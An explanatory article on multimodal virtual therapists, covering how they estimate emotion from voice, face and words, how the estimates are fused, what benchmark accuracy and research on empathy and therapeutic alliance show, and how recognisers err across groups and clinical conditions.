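# Virtual therapists that read voices and faces, and the risks of simulated empathy

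## What a multimodal virtual therapist is

A multimodal virtual therapist is a computer program that holds counselling conversations by voice. It is called multimodal because it uses more than one channel of information, usually how the client sounds, how they look and what they say. The client is anyone who talks to it, patient or not. The program estimates how the client feels, composes a reply and speaks it, often through an animated face on a screen. In current designs, the words usually come from a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text. Some LLMs also take in sound and video.

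Suppose such a program asks a student how the week has gone, and the student says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, looking away from the screen. A text chatbot would receive only the words, which on their own are mildly good news. A voice agent would also receive the prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, pace and pauses of speech. Here the pitch would vary little, the volume would be low, and there might be a long pause before the answer. An agent with a camera would also pick up the averted eyes and a face that hardly moved. *Learning When to Ask* (2025), which describes humanoid robots for mental-health interviews, cites a large literature linking prosody, facial movement, gaze and posture to symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress.

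A disagreement between channels, or emotional mismatch, can come from concealment, but also from mixed feelings, a person's usual manner or the situation. In *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*, a research proposal on hidden feelings, Wang and Zhou (2026) therefore warn against treating a mismatch as proof that someone is not fine. The student may be tired, or reading a message on another screen. Talking to a machine also changes people's faces. In the user study *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), people who treated the conversation as a test furrowed their brows or went still, and the software mistook their concentration for anger or disgust. It also tended to classify people as currently upset when they told an old story with words like "scared" in it, even when they finished the conversation at ease. The voice and face data therefore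 give the program a reason to ask a second question ("You sounded a bit tired just then. Was it a long week?"), but not enough evidence to announce that the student is sad.

### From signal to spoken reply

Getting from "I'm fine" to that second question takes four stages: the system has to recognise, combine, reply and deliver.

Recognition starts from raw sound and video. Speech-to-text software transcribes what the client said, speech emotion recognition estimates emotion from how they said it, and facial emotion recognition estimates it from images of their face. Each estimate is either a category such as "sad" or a position on two scales, valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Gloom, for example, is low on both scales, while contentment is low only in arousal and panic is low only in valence. The scales are coarse and place anger and fear close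 together, even though a counsellor would answer an angry client quite differently from a frightened one.

In an invented example where valence and arousal both run from −1 to 1, the student's words might score +0.3 for valence. The voice might score −0.2 for valence and −0.6 for arousal. The face might score 0, with low confidence because the student has turned away. The system then combines these estimates, along with their timings and the transcript.

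Combination, or fusion, merges the estimates from the three channels into one. A plain average of the three valence scores is about 0.03, which is neutral and hides the important fact that the words and the voice disagree. A more useful result would report low energy, an unclear mood, and words that are more positive than the voice. The system in *Learning When to Ask* tracks a separate confidence for each channel, so a poor view of the face can count for less than a clear recording of the voice.

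The reply stage takes this summary together with the transcript and the earlier conversation. It chooses an action (asking a question, reflecting the feeling back, suggesting an exercise, or pointing to human help) and generates the text, sometimes with an instruction about tone. Delivery then turns the text into speech and moves the face in time with it. Part of delivery happens while the client is still talking, because a listener who gives no backchannels, such as nods or "mm-hm", soon seems absent. The client's reaction becomes new input for recognition.

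*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes EmoCBT, a clear example of how modules hand over to one another. EmoCBT borrows from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on the thoughts behind a feeling. One module sorts each message into green, yellow or red. Green messages get a friendly reply. Yellow messages go to a second module, which picks out emotions such as anxiety or self-doubt and asks the client which to talk about first. A third module then leads a CBT-style conversation about that emotion. A red message ends the dialogue and brings up helplines and counselling services. A virtual human presents the replies, but EmoCBT detects emotion from words alone, with no voice or facial signals to combine with them. It would treat a cheerful "I'm fine" and a flat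 one as the same message, and presumably sort both as green.

The boundaries between stages are not always this visible. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLMs in mental health, notes that multimodal models can process prosody and facial expressions directly. Such a model can go from recording to reply in one pass. It still has to do the work of all four stages, but it may not produce a separate estimate of the client's mood that anyone can inspect.

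### What counts as a virtual therapist

The term covers software that conducts the conversation itself. Hu and colleagues sort the uses of LLMs in mental health into assessment, therapy, training (where the model plays a patient for student counsellors) and help for professionals with notes and treatment plans. A program that watches a video session and alerts a human therapist that the client seems distressed falls in the last category, even if it runs the same recognition models as a virtual therapist. The difference matters for safety because a human therapist can discard a bad reading before it affects the client, while a virtual therapist acts on it.

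Some systems are borderline cases. In a preliminary study for EmoCBT, Wen and colleagues had four psychologists supervise a virtual human as it talked with an actor playing a stressed first-year student. Software graded the stress and proposed replies, which the psychologists could approve, edit or replace. They often approved replies to calm or moderately stressed messages unchanged, but frequently rewrote replies to highly stressed ones because they found the replies vague, short on empathy or "robotic". The study was small and used an actor, but the psychologists intervened most where a mistake would do the most harm.

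Avatar therapy looks similar on screen, but a clinician speaks through the animated figure. Typically, the client hears distressing voices and has designed the figure to represent the voice. Laboratory studies often use a comparable arrangement, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a hidden researcher controls what the figure says. Both provide evidence about how people respond to a talking face, but little about whether software can find the right words.

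Many people also use general chatbots for support, and some of these now have voices and can use a camera. A virtual therapist may well run on the same LLM, but unlike a general chatbot, it is designed around a course of treatment, with agreed goals and a planned route to human help. In practice the distinction is not always clear, and a client in distress may not notice it.

An embodied conversational agent is a conversational program with an animated face or body that speaks, looks and gestures. Provoost, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Embodied Conversational Agents in Clinical Psychology*, divide such agents into an interface that takes in information, computer models that work out a response, and the body that presents it. Some of these agents are not therapists, such as a character that helps customers in a web shop, and some virtual therapists, such as voice-only counsellors, have no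 body. The interface can be as simple as an online questionnaire, so an agent may have a very expressive face but no way to sense the client's.

### Empathy, alliance and engagement

Psychologists usually divide empathy into recognising what another person feels, sharing the feeling to some degree, being concerned about the person, and communicating that concern. Someone can have some of these parts without the others. A shy friend may understand your feeling, share it and care about you, but still say nothing helpful, while a con artist can recognise the feeling and express concern without being concerned.

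A virtual therapist tries to recognise a client's feelings and express empathy. It is not known to share those feelings or to be concerned, so its behaviour is called simulated empathy. Whether this is a kind of empathy is a separate dispute. Researchers mostly measure perceived empathy, which is a client's or rater's judgement of whether the agent understood and cared. This measures expression, and an agent can score well without recognising any feeling, because a reply such as "that sounds hard" fits many situations.

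Perceived empathy interests psychotherapy researchers partly because it is associated with a strong therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on the therapy's goals and tasks. Questionnaires measure the alliance with statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other." *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018) combined 53 studies and found that therapists perceived as empathic and genuine tended to have a stronger alliance with their clients.

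The alliance is one of the steadier predictors of therapy outcomes. In *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients. In face-to-face therapy, the correlation between alliance and outcome was r = .278 (95% confidence interval .256 to .299). Squaring r shows that only about 8% of the variation in outcome is associated with variation in alliance, the figure *Psychotherapy Works* gives. Still, the association held across treatment approaches, countries and ways of measuring, and four earlier meta-analyses found correlations between .21 and .28.

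The 8% can't all be attributed to the relationship, because clients who are already getting better have good reason to think well of their therapist. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022), which used individual patients' data, found that a better alliance preceded fewer symptoms, and vice versa.

Online treatment is the closer comparison for a virtual therapist. *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026) combined 40 samples with 2,864 participants and found a somewhat smaller overall correlation, .21. It also split the alliance into its components:

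| Component of the alliance | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|
| Agreement on tasks | .25 |
| Agreement on goals | .19 |
| Bond | .12 |

A warm voice and an attentive face seem most likely to affect the bond, which is the weakest predictor of the three. Whether the same pattern holds for software therapists is an open question. If it does, a program that explains what an exercise is for may help clients more than one that nods at the right moments.

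Engagement, by contrast, is how much and for how long a client uses the agent. It is easy to log but also easy to misread, since the log looks the same whether a client comes back every night for helpful conversations or just for company. Liking the agent does not show that it helps, either. Provoost and colleagues point out that users can be fully satisfied with an agent while the average treatment outcome does not improve.

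### Origins

Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab gave affective computing its name in a 1995 technical report. *Affective Computing* defined the field as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Its main example was a computer piano teacher that follows the pupil's face as well as the playing, sets harder exercises when the pupil is pleased and slows down at signs of frustration. Picard also anticipated the student who says "I'm fine", noting that a speaker may insist she is confident while a listener hears fear in her voice. Her 1997 book of the same title added "deliberately" before "influences", and listed among the field's aims giving computers the ability to recognise and express emotions and to respond intelligently to human ones.

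Timothy Bickmore's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Relational Agents*, then introduced programs designed to build and maintain long-term social and emotional relationships with their users. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard tested one with 101 people who wanted to exercise more. An animated adviser called Laura talked with users on their home computers for about ten minutes a day over a month. With one group, Laura made small talk, used humour, expressed sympathy, referred to earlier conversations and moved closer to the viewer. A second group got the same exercise advice without these features, and a third had no agent.

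Users of the relational version liked Laura more than users of the plainer version did (5.21 against 4.61 on average) and had a stronger wish to continue with her. At the last session, 69% of them chose the farewell "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over "Bye", against 35% of the other group. On the alliance questionnaire, which the researchers had reworded to say that Laura understood the user "at least in the best way she can", only the bond score was significantly higher; agreement on tasks and goals was not. Users of the relational version also did not exercise significantly more. The program did not sense emotion. Laura spoke from a script and users answered from menus, so she expressed sympathy when a user clicked on a line saying they felt bad.

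Embodied agents then spread into clinical psychology, mostly in small trials. Provoost and colleagues found 49 studies published up to July 2015. Of these, 26 concerned autism, usually to train social skills, and averaged about 15 participants each. Ten concerned depression. The agents could express much more than they could detect. In the autism studies, 18 of the 26 used agents that spoke, but only three let the user speak to the agent. Systems that took in both speech and nonverbal behaviour, such as the virtual interviewer SimSensei, were rare. In the whole review, 43 applications were still in development or piloting, and few studies tested in a controlled way whether symptoms improved. Among the more rigorous evaluations, only one compared automated support with support from a real person, and its agent was a photograph of a clinician beside prewritten messages.

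## Reading emotion from the voice and the face

The embodied agents of the 2010s could express far more emotion than they could detect. Detection software is now common, and a developer can download a free model that assigns an emotion label to a few seconds of speech or a frame of video.

*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognising the expression a face displays from inferring the state behind it, such as felt emotion, pain or depression. A counsellor mostly wants to know the person's state, but most published accuracy figures are for recognising expressions.

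### From sound to an estimate

Software first finds where the client is speaking and splits that speech into segments, usually at pauses. A long segment gives more evidence but may cover a change of mood, while a short one may contain only a "yeah". The student's "I'm fine" lasts about a second, which gives any recogniser very little evidence.

The next step turns each segment into numbers. Older systems relied on features that experts chose by hand. The software measures the pitch, loudness and spectrum (how the sound's energy spreads over low and high frequencies) in a window of about 30 milliseconds that slides along the recording. It may also measure jitter and shimmer, small irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next that make a voice sound rough or shaky. It then calculates the average and spread of these measurements over the segment, and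 adds the speaking rate and the length of the pauses. The student's segment would show low average loudness and a small spread in pitch.

Finally, a classifier trained on labelled recordings turns the summary into an estimate. It may return a probability for each category, such as 0.6 for neutral, 0.3 for sad and 0.1 for everything else, or it may return positions on the scales of valence and arousal. Often there is a third scale, dominance, for how much in control the person seems, which helps to tell anger from fear.

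Pretrained speech models have largely replaced the hand-chosen features. Developers train a large network on unlabelled speech by hiding parts of each recording and having the network infer the missing parts. *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner et al., 2022) compared seven such models, pretrained on between 960 and 436,000 hours of speech. The larger models convert the raw sound wave into a list of numbers every 20 milliseconds, then pass these lists through 24 layers that update each list using information from the rest of the segment. Wagner and colleagues averaged the result over time, added a small output network, and fine-tuned the model on 62 hours of labelled podcast speech to estimate arousal, dominance and valence.

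### Why arousal is easier to detect than valence

Emotional arousal makes a person breathe harder and tense the muscles of the throat, so the voice gets louder, higher and faster. Joy and rage both have this effect. A football fan cheering a goal and one shouting at the referee may produce much the same pitch and loudness, and their words show which is which.

To compare systems on these scales, researchers use the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and about 0 for none. *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition* (2026) gives the formula:

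CCC = 2σ_tp / (σ_t² + σ_p² + (μ_t − μ_p)²)

Here t stands for the labels and p for the predictions, σ_tp is their covariance, σ² is a variance and μ is a mean. The last term penalises predictions that rise and fall with the labels but are consistently too high or too low, an error that an ordinary correlation ignores. If the labels have a standard deviation of 0.2 and every prediction is exactly 0.2 too high, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 0.67.

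Wagner and colleagues trained one network without pretraining, and it scored .658 for arousal and .248 for valence. Their best pretrained model scored .745 for arousal and .635 for valence. The previous best system, which did not use a transformer (a network whose layers combine information from across the whole recording), had scored .377 for valence.

To find out where the improvement came from, they had a speech synthesiser read out transcripts of test clips, which kept the words but discarded the original speakers' delivery. The best pretrained model still scored .426 for valence on these synthetic clips, whereas the network trained from scratch dropped to zero. So pretraining had improved valence scores largely by letting the model pick up what people said, even though nobody had given it a transcript.

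Developers add a voice channel to a virtual therapist mainly for cases where delivery and words disagree. But a model that gets its valence score largely from words may rate a flat "I'm fine" as mildly positive, just as a text classifier would. Its arousal estimate is probably more independent of the words.

If words carry most of the valence, a system might not need the sound. In *Deep learning-based dimensional emotion recognition for conversational agent-based cognitive behavioral therapy*, Striegl, Richter and colleagues (2024) built a voice assistant that transcribes the client's speech and estimates emotion from the text. The estimates correlated with the labels at .90 for valence and .77 for arousal. Those figures look better than any from audio, but they partly measure how well the model recovers dictionary entries, because Striegl and colleagues produced many of the labels by looking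 up the scores for a category such as "sad" in an emotion dictionary.

### From video to an estimate

A face recogniser starts by finding the face in each frame. It then locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth and uses them to rotate and scale the face into a standard position.

Some systems then measure action units, the visible muscle movements defined in the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed. Action unit 4 lowers the brows, 6 raises the cheeks, and 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Anyone with the video can check an output such as "action unit 12, moderate", whereas "happy" adds an interpretation. Many current systems skip action units and feed the cropped image to a neural network that returns emotion categories or valence and arousal.

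A blink or a shadow can throw off frame-by-frame estimates for a few frames, so systems smooth them. *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026) describes a fairly light pipeline for Aff-Wild2, a collection of everyday videos with valence and arousal labels for every frame. A pretrained face model processes each frame, a small network estimates valence and arousal from the output, and a sliding window averages the estimates across neighbouring frames. The pipeline reached a CCC of .510 for valence and .615 for arousal, compared with .24 and .20 for a baseline network.

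Talking makes facial expressions harder to read because speech and expression use the same muscles. An "ee" stretches the lips much as a smile does, a "p" or an "m" presses them together as anger can, and an "oh" can look like surprise. At 30 frames a second, a syllable lasts around six frames, so a classifier that looks at single frames may report a different emotion for each vowel. Averaging over a second or two removes much of this error, but it also hides a real expression that lasted half a second. Speech affects the eyes and brows less, though people also raise their brows for emphasis.

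The camera gets its clearest view of a client's face while the client is listening to the program, but in counselling the client does much of the talking. Even a listening face can be misread, because concentration can look like anger, as the earlier user study of proactive agents found. Georgiou and colleagues list other problems with ordinary footage, such as turned heads, glasses, hands over the face, uneven light and blur. Several of these can occur at once, for example when a client sits with a lamp behind them and a hand on their chin.

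### Accuracy on spontaneous and acted material

Most recent voice results come from MSP-Podcast, a collection of spontaneous speech from English podcasts. At least five people rated each clip, and the average of their ratings on each scale serves as the correct answer (*How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, 2026).

Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, trained 43 voice models to sort these clips into four classes. They scored the models by unweighted average recall, which is the share of clips a model gets right within each class, averaged over the classes. A model that labels every clip "neutral" scores .25. The best model scored .650 after tuning.

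A model of the same design, trained on the podcasts, scored .806 on EmoDB, in which ten actors speak fixed German sentences. It did better there than on podcasts, even though it had never trained on EmoDB. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the actors' very prototypical delivery. Acting doesn't always make the task easy, though. The same design scored .617 on IEMOCAP, in which pairs of actors play out scripted and improvised conversations.

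More categories make the task harder. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* drew 93 research teams, and one of its tasks was to tell eight emotions apart in podcast clips, with 400 test clips of each. Systems were scored on macro-F1, which combines the share of each emotion's clips that the system found with the share of its detections that were right, then averages the results across emotions. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used the words as well as the voice and finished among the top three, with a score just above .41. The winning system in the task on emotional scales, described in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun,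 Feng and colleagues, 2025), also used both words and voice.

| Material | Input | Task | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast, spontaneous | Voice | 4 classes | .650 average recall | Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues |
| EmoDB, acted | Voice | 4 classes | .806 average recall | Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues |
| IEMOCAP, acted | Voice | 4 classes | .617 average recall | Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues |
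| MSP-Podcast, spontaneous | Voice | 8 classes | above .37 macro-F1 | Feng and colleagues |
| MSP-Podcast, spontaneous | Voice and words | 8 classes | above .41 macro-F1 | Feng and colleagues |
| MSP-Podcast, spontaneous | Voice and words | Arousal / valence | .683 / .642 CCC | Lertpetchpun and colleagues |
| Aff-Wild2, everyday video | Face | Arousal / valence | .615 / .510 CCC | *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* |

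Faces show a similar contrast. Classifiers have for years scored above 95% on laboratory recordings of people making expressions on request, such as the Extended Cohn–Kanade set.

Even the podcast scores make the models look somewhat better than they are, because the four-class test leaves out clips on which the raters could not agree. Such clips made up about 19% of the training data in the 2025 challenge, and a virtual therapist has to respond to ambiguous speech too. Background noise also lowers scores. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues added city sounds as loud as the speech, the score of their strongest model before tuning fell from .609 to .546. They also found almost no relationship between a model's year of publication and its score, and describe a plateau since pretrained transformers arrived.

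Papers that promise clinical uses often test their systems on acted speech, which is easier to classify. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026) compared the motives stated in speech-emotion papers with the data they used. Of the sixteen papers that cited healthcare as a motive, eleven used speech that was almost entirely acted. When a company advertises 80% or 90% accuracy, the figure may be correct for the recordings it tested, but those recordings may sound nothing like its clients.

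### Asking a multimodal LLM

A developer today might ask a multimodal LLM what a client's face or voice expresses instead of using the specialised recognisers. The available tests mostly cover models from 2025, so current models may well do better, but the kinds of error the tested models made are still informative.

*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 11,072 photographs of faces, with a list of emotions to choose from. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 61.55% of the time, compared with 12.5% to 14.3% for guessing. Most models recognised happiness well, but the best score for contempt was about 20%. GPT-5 scored 23% overall, largely because it answered "neutral" when an image was blurry. This error would be easy to miss in a counselling product, where a client with a poor webcam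 could seem calm in every session.

With voices, the models relied on the words. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, used recordings of bland sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken so that only the delivery conveyed the emotion. The audio models got 17% to 35% right, compared with 12.5% by chance. Adding a transcript to the recording lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score from 34% to about 20%. On clips without words, such as laughs and sighs, the models scored between 16% and 23%, less than the 33% or so they would have scored by always choosing the most common emotion.

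Some audio LLMs seem to misread emotion in speech because their language component makes too little use of the information it receives. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) examined four of these models by training simple classifiers on the signal that each model's audio component passes to its language component. In three of the four, that signal still contained plenty of information about emotional prosody. Better training might teach the language component to use it.

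In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested two open audio LLMs on 35 speech collections in 15 languages. Without extra training, both did worse than specialised recognisers on all 30 collections that allowed a comparison. Rewording the request changed one model's score by more than 20 points on 11 collections. The LLMs' one advantage was that their answers resembled the spread of opinion among human listeners. For counselling, "some people would hear irritation here, others tiredness" may be a more useful output than a single label.

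### Whose emotion the label records

All these scores measure agreement with a person's label, and for spontaneous material that person is almost always an observer. In VoxEmo's catalogue, the labels for all seven collections of natural speech record what listeners perceived, while those for most of the acted collections record what the actor meant to express. If five strangers rate the student's "I'm fine" as neutral, a classifier that answers "neutral" is scored as correct, even if the student is miserable.

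How much this matters depends on how closely observers' labels match speakers' own reports. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested this on 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. Speakers rated their own arousal and valence right after talking, and outside observers rated the recordings. The two sets of ratings agreed modestly on valence, with a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of about .3, and not at all on arousal (−.039).

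The models also had trouble predicting how speakers rated their own emotions. A voice model trained on podcast ratings predicted observers' arousal ratings of the monologues with a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of .48, but the speakers' own ratings with a CCC of only .029. Voice models have traditionally estimated arousal better than other dimensions of emotion, yet here the estimates contained almost no information about how activated people said they felt. For valence, a text model's CCC fell from .64 with observers' ratings to about .31 with speakers' own.

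The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because each self-rating covers two minutes of speech in which arousal may rise and fall. Self-reports also contain errors. But agreement on arousal remained poor even when the estimates were averaged over the whole monologue. Agreement was much higher on IEMOCAP, but there the actors rated their own performances after watching the recordings, which put them nearly in the position of an observer.

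El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate how personally significant each monologue was to its speaker. The same model predicted self-reported valence from the transcript with a CCC of about .8 for the most significant monologues and near zero for the least significant. This result is more encouraging for therapy, where clients often talk about things that matter to them and their words may therefore reveal more than a podcast guest's do. That is an extrapolation, since these speakers weren't clients, and it doesn't extend to arousal.

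### Do faces express feelings?

The best-known objection to facial emotion recognition is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues. The paper reviews the evidence for the "common view" that people scowl in anger, smile in happiness and frown in sadness regularly enough for an observer to infer the feeling from the face.

Inferring an emotion from an expression requires the expression to be reliable, meaning that it usually appears when the person has the emotion, and specific, meaning that it seldom appears otherwise. Barrett and colleagues found a link between expressions and emotions that was above chance, but with weak reliability and specificity. In studies of adults in urban, Western settings, people scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating or confused, or have just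 heard a bad joke.

In an invented example, a client is angry 5% of the time and scowls during 30% of that time. The client also scowls during 5% of the remaining time, perhaps because the screen is hard to read. In 100 minutes, that makes 1.5 minutes of angry scowling and 4.75 minutes of other scowling. Software that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be right about 24% of the time it reported anger. Better image recognition would not help, because the software already identifies the scowls correctly.

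Barrett and colleagues also criticised the studies behind the common view, many of which showed people posed photographs and a short list of emotion words. When participants had to use their own words, agreement fell, and results from small-scale societies were weaker still. In the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, for example, people tended to read the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as a threat.

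Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions* (2019). They accept that a theory of six emotions, each with a fixed facial expression, is poor, but argue that refuting it tells us little about expression in general. People distinguish dozens of emotions, they argue, including embarrassment and sympathy, and express them in blends that also involve the voice and body. On this view, earlier studies found weak links between emotion and expression partly because they used too few categories.

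They followed this with *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), which used neural networks to label facial expressions and social situations in about six million online videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to go with particular situations, such as weddings, fireworks or sports, and about 70% of these associations held across twelve regions of the world. This is good evidence that facial movements carry information about what is going on around a person.

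It is weaker evidence about feelings. Barrett, commenting on the study in *Nature*, pointed out that the network had learned its expression labels from human raters, who were English speakers in India. It applied their judgements to faces across the world, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. (Cowen also founded Hume AI, a company that builds emotion-recognition models, so he had a commercial stake in the question.)

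Older evidence is more relevant to therapy than the debate over universals. In *The Tie That Binds?* (2005), Iris Mauss, Robert Levenson and colleagues had people rate their feelings while watching a film that was funny in parts and sad in others. Each person's facial expressions tracked their amusement closely and their sadness moderately well. So a face may show that someone's mood has shifted even if it is a poor guide to what a stranger feels.

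### Clients with reduced or unusual expression

Many people who seek counselling have conditions that change how they look and sound. Schizophrenia, for example, can reduce how much emotion people show without reducing how much they feel. Ann Kring and John Neale (1996) showed emotional film clips to people with and without schizophrenia. The patients' faces moved less, but they reported at least as much emotion, and their skin conductance, a bodily sign of arousal, was more reactive. A system that read only their faces would have judged them calm. Alberto Parola and colleagues (2020), in *Voice patterns in schizophrenia*, pooled studies of patients' speech and found that patients paused longer and spoke more slowly. Their pitch also varied less, but this effect was weaker.

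Depressed people also tend to speak more slowly, quietly and monotonously. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that pretrained voice models represent a speaker's average pitch much better than the variation around it, which determines how flat a voice sounds. A flat voice is also ambiguous, because some people are monotonous when they are well. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) bases the finding in its title on 189 clinical interviews.

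Facial expressions can be misleading signs of depression. In *Nonverbal social withdrawal in depression* (2014), Jeffrey Girard, Jeffrey Cohn and colleagues measured facial movements, called action units, in patients whose symptoms changed over time. When their depression was severe, patients smiled less, but they also pulled down the corners of their lips less, a movement in the standard "sad" face. They more often tightened the corners of the mouth, which textbooks associate with contempt. A classifier built around the standard expressions might therefore detect less sadness as the depression got worse.

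*Facial Expression Production in Autism* (Dominic Trevisan and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of the available experiments. Autistic participants made facial expressions less often and for less time than non-autistic participants, and observers rated their expressions as less accurate, though the expressions were not less intense. Emotion classifiers learn from observers' ratings, so they are likely to have the same difficulty with autistic faces.

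Medication can also make emotions harder to read from the face. Antipsychotic drugs can cause stiffness like that of Parkinson's disease, including a mask-like face, and some people on antidepressants say their emotions feel blunted. Stiffness can keep a feeling from showing, while people with blunted emotions may have less feeling to show. A virtual therapist can't tell these apart from video alone, but it might if it asked about medication.

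Few studies have directly tested emotion recognisers on therapy clients, partly because the recordings are confidential. In *Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Contextual Analysis in Therapy Sessions*, Jafri, Patil and colleagues cite this confidentiality as a reason for prompting an existing video model instead of training one on patients. They call their preliminary results promising, but that does not establish how often the system is right about a patient whose face shows little expression.

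### Error gaps by race, age, gender and language

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Lauren Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems, Face++ and Microsoft's. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's system rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this gap disappeared as smiles widened. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its emotion recognition feature, so the exact results are out of date. The bias on ambiguous faces is still worrying for virtual therapy, because clients rarely smile widely while listening to a question.

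*Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (Eugenia Kim and colleagues, 2021) found that commercial systems were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older adults. Wrinkles and folds can look like part of a facial expression, and many training sets include few older people.

The gender gap in reading emotion from the voice has narrowed. Wagner and colleagues cite an earlier system whose concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for arousal on podcasts was .234 lower for women than for men. In their own pretrained models, the gaps were mostly a few hundredths, with some favoring women and others favoring men.

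Language affects valence most, because the models rely on words to judge it. Wagner and colleagues' two models with multilingual pretraining scored .448 and .359 for valence on English podcasts, against .635 for the best model pretrained on English, while all three did about equally well on arousal. In VoxEmo, asking Qwen2-Audio to transcribe the speech before naming the emotion helped on six of the seven natural collections, all except the Urdu one. Culture also affects the labels. Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady (2002) combined studies from many countries and found that people judge emotions somewhat better in members of their own national or ethnic group, so a system trained on one group's judgements may do worse with everyone else.

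Group averages can hide large differences between individuals. Wagner and colleagues looked at 19 speakers with at least 200 clips each, and all their models did badly on arousal for the same two people. Neither could learn this from the product's published accuracy. One remedy is to compare each client with their own earlier sessions, so that a habitually flat voice counts as normal for that person. But the program then needs several sessions to learn what is normal, and a client who is already depressed at the first session will supply a depressed baseline.

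## Combining voice, face and words into one estimate

Voice and face recognisers both make many mistakes, but not always the same ones. Traffic noise spoils only the sound, and a lamp behind the client spoils only the video. Combining the channels can therefore cancel out some errors, but it can also hide a disagreement between the channels, as the plain average did with the student's "I'm fine".

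### Four fusion designs

Early fusion joins the channels before classification. The system puts the numbers describing the voice, face and words end to end in one list, and a single classifier learns from it. The classifier can learn combinations, for instance that a smile means something different with a slow, quiet voice than with a lively one. *A Baseline Multimodal Approach to Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) mentions two drawbacks: the channels have to line up in time, and the list can get very long.

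If the client switches the camera off, the classifier still requires numbers for the face. A developer can fill the gap with zeros, but unless the training data contained such gaps, the classifier will process the zeros as measurements of a real face. Noisy audio causes a similar problem because it shifts many of the numbers at once, and the system has no separate voice estimate to discard.

Late fusion runs a separate classifier on each channel and combines the outputs by a vote or a weighted average. If the camera is off, the system averages the remaining outputs. Noise is harder to handle, because a voice classifier can give a wrong label a high confidence score when the recording is bad, and a fixed weight gives that output as much influence as one from a clear recording. Each classifier also receives only one channel, so none can learn what a smile means when it comes with a sad voice.

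How a system combines voice, face and words seems to matter in practice. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (2026) trained separate classifiers on single channels, on pairs and on all three together, then weighted their outputs by how much the inputs had contributed to each prediction. This consistently beat a plain average of probabilities on two standard datasets. It matched early fusion on one and did slightly better on the other.

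Cross-modal attention uses one channel, such as speech, to weight the parts of another, such as video. For each moment of speech, the network scores how relevant each video frame is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the frames in those proportions. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three frames become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights add up to 1 even when the camera is off, so three blank frames with equal scores get a third each and are mixed in as if they were real video, unless the developer makes the network skip them.

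The depression recogniser in *Towards Stable Cross-Domain Depression Recognition under Missing Modalities* (2025) uses attention to combine voice and face when both are present. If one is missing, the other bypasses the attention step, and if both are missing, the system uses only the transcript. *MERP* (2026) examined a network with multiple attention layers and found that repeated fusion amplified the effect of a missing channel, damaging the evidence for some emotions more than for others. Its own design compresses the channels into a small summary of fixed size and does the deeper processing there.

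The newest option is a single multimodal LLM that takes in voice, face and words together. As Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, separate encoders convert sound and video into a form that the language model can process alongside text, and the model writes its answer. Older systems needed the types of input they were trained on, but a developer can leave video out of a request to a multimodal LLM.

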